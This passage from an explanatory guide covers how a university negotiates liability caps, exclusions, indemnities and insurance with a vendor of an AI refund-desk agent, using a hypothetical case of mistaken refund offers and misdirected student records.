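Suppose the university pays the vendor $60,000 a year and decides to honour all 400 refund promises, which total $200,000. With a cap of one year's fees, the university bears at least $140,000 of that. With a cap of three years' fees, the vendor might pay up to $180,000, leaving the university with at least $20,000. The last column covers the case where the university honours only the $80,000 in promises that students had relied on.

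| Cap | Most the vendor pays | Least the university bears of $200,000 | Least it bears of $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees paid so far, three months into the contract | $15,000 | $185,000 | $65,000 |
| One year's fees | $60,000 | $140,000 | $20,000 |
| Three years' fees | $180,000 | $20,000 | Nothing |

The wording in the first row is common. A cap equal to the fees "paid in the previous 12 months" is very low at the start of a contract, when the university has the least experience of the software. The university should ask for a cap of those fees or a fixed sum, whichever is higher.

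These are minimum losses because the same cap usually covers every claim. If the university has already recovered $40,000 for notifying students about the misdirected records, only $20,000 of a one-year cap remains for the refunds. The vendor will also argue that the university caused part of the loss by ignoring the notice.

The cap may not matter if the vendor has broken no promise. Many vendors supply AI software "as is", which EPIC (2026), an insurance broker, says transfers the risk of inaccurate outputs to the buyer. EPIC suggests negotiating measurable service levels. For the refund desk, the vendor could promise that 99.5% of refund offers in a monthly sample will match the schedule. A weekend with 400 false offers would then be a clear breach. The contract should also state that fee credits for a missed target aren't the university's only remedy.

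An exclusion clause can reduce recovery to nothing. The published terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Salesforce all exclude *consequential* losses, which are roughly those that arise from a customer's particular circumstances rather than from the failure itself. OpenAI's agreement made exceptions, including for breaches of security and confidentiality. The vendor would probably call the refunds consequential, because the university could have cancelled many of the offers. The contract can avoid that dispute by listing the losses that count as direct: refunds the university reasonably honours, notices to students, file recovery and the cost of dealing with regulators.

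### Indemnities in both directions

A better indemnity would cover the claims a refund desk is likely to produce. Baker Botts suggests seeking cover for regulatory enforcement as well as claims by outsiders. An article in the National Law Review recommends a separate indemnity for data breaches, and one for biased or inaccurate outputs if the vendor will agree. It also advises setting the cap at a multiple of the fees. With a separate, higher cap for data breaches, losses from refunds and misdirected records would not both count against the same $60,000.

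The university should also read its own promises to the vendor carefully. Salesforce's customers must defend it against third-party claims that arise from customer data, unless the claim arises from Salesforce's own breach. If one of the 900 California students sued a vendor with similar terms, the vendor might ask the university to pay its legal costs. Under Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the liability cap doesn't apply to either side's indemnity, so a customer could owe far more than a year's fees. The university should limit its indemnity to claims caused by its own unlawful instructions or data.

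### Insurance behind the promise

A large indemnity from a small vendor may be worth little. If a faulty release affects 200 universities at once, all of them will claim against the same vendor, whose own claim against the model developer may be subject to a single cap. Honigman, a US law firm, reports that insurers increasingly limited or excluded AI losses during 2025 and 2026, and asks what an indemnity is worth without adequate insurance.

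The university should therefore read the vendor's policy exclusions as well as its insurance certificate. It should also ask whether the limit applies to each customer or is shared by all of them. A $1 million limit shared by 200 universities comes to $5,000 each. The university should check its own policies in the same way, because a cyber policy may cover the misdirected records but not promises the university chooses to honour. Before paying the 160 students, it should find out whether its insurer has to agree.

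### Why the cap doesn't bind students

The Madrid student who lost her photographs never agreed to the liability cap between the university and the vendor, so she can claim her full loss from the vendor even if the vendor has already paid the university $60,000. A clause excluding third-party beneficiaries, such as the one in Salesforce's agreement, stops outsiders from enforcing the contract but doesn't remove claims that the law gives them independently.

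The cap also matters when the defendants divide the compensation between them. Suppose the university pays the Madrid students $100,000 for the misdirected records, and a court finds the vendor three-quarters responsible. The vendor's share is $75,000, but it may argue that the cap limits what it owes the university to $60,000, or to nothing if the refunds have used up the cap. Whether that argument succeeds depends on the clause and the governing law. The university can prevent the argument by exempting from the cap any share of compensation that a court assigns to the vendor.

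### When the vendor won't negotiate

A small university can start from existing drafts. Business Law Today (2024) offers a buyer-side model addendum for AI contracts, though it is written for larger purchases. National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) reports that customers increasingly attach AI terms to vendor agreements, much as they began to attach data processing terms some years ago. A vendor that has accepted such an addendum from one customer has less reason to refuse one from another.

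Buying together also helps organisations negotiate better terms. OpenAI's services agreement for US government buyers omits the wording under which a customer accepts the terms by using the service. The change is modest, but it suggests that large buyers can alter a standard form. A university consortium or state purchasing scheme may be able to obtain notice periods and caps that no member could obtain alone.

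If the vendor refuses to raise the cap, the university can offer to pay for a higher one. Suppose the university estimates a 5% chance of a $200,000 loss each year. Moving from a one-year to a three-year cap would let it recover up to $120,000 more, so the change is worth up to $6,000 a year on average. A vendor that refuses an indemnity for inaccurate outputs may still accept duties to detect errors or involve a person, as the National Law Review's article suggests. For the refund desk, those duties may be worth more than the indemnity, since they prevent losses and don't depend on the vendor's solvency.

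The university can also reduce the loss without the vendor's consent. It can route the AI agent's outgoing email through its own server and hold any refund offers beyond the first 40 each day. At $500 an offer, two unattended days would then produce at most $40,000 of mistaken promises instead of $200,000. More strictly, the university could let the AI agent draft refund offers and have staff send them, although this would reduce the savings.

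The university can't give up the terms that data protection law or FERPA requires unless it keeps student records out of the product. On other terms, it can sign for one year instead of three, accept small refunds at first, and ask again for stronger terms at renewal, when the vendor could lose it as a customer.
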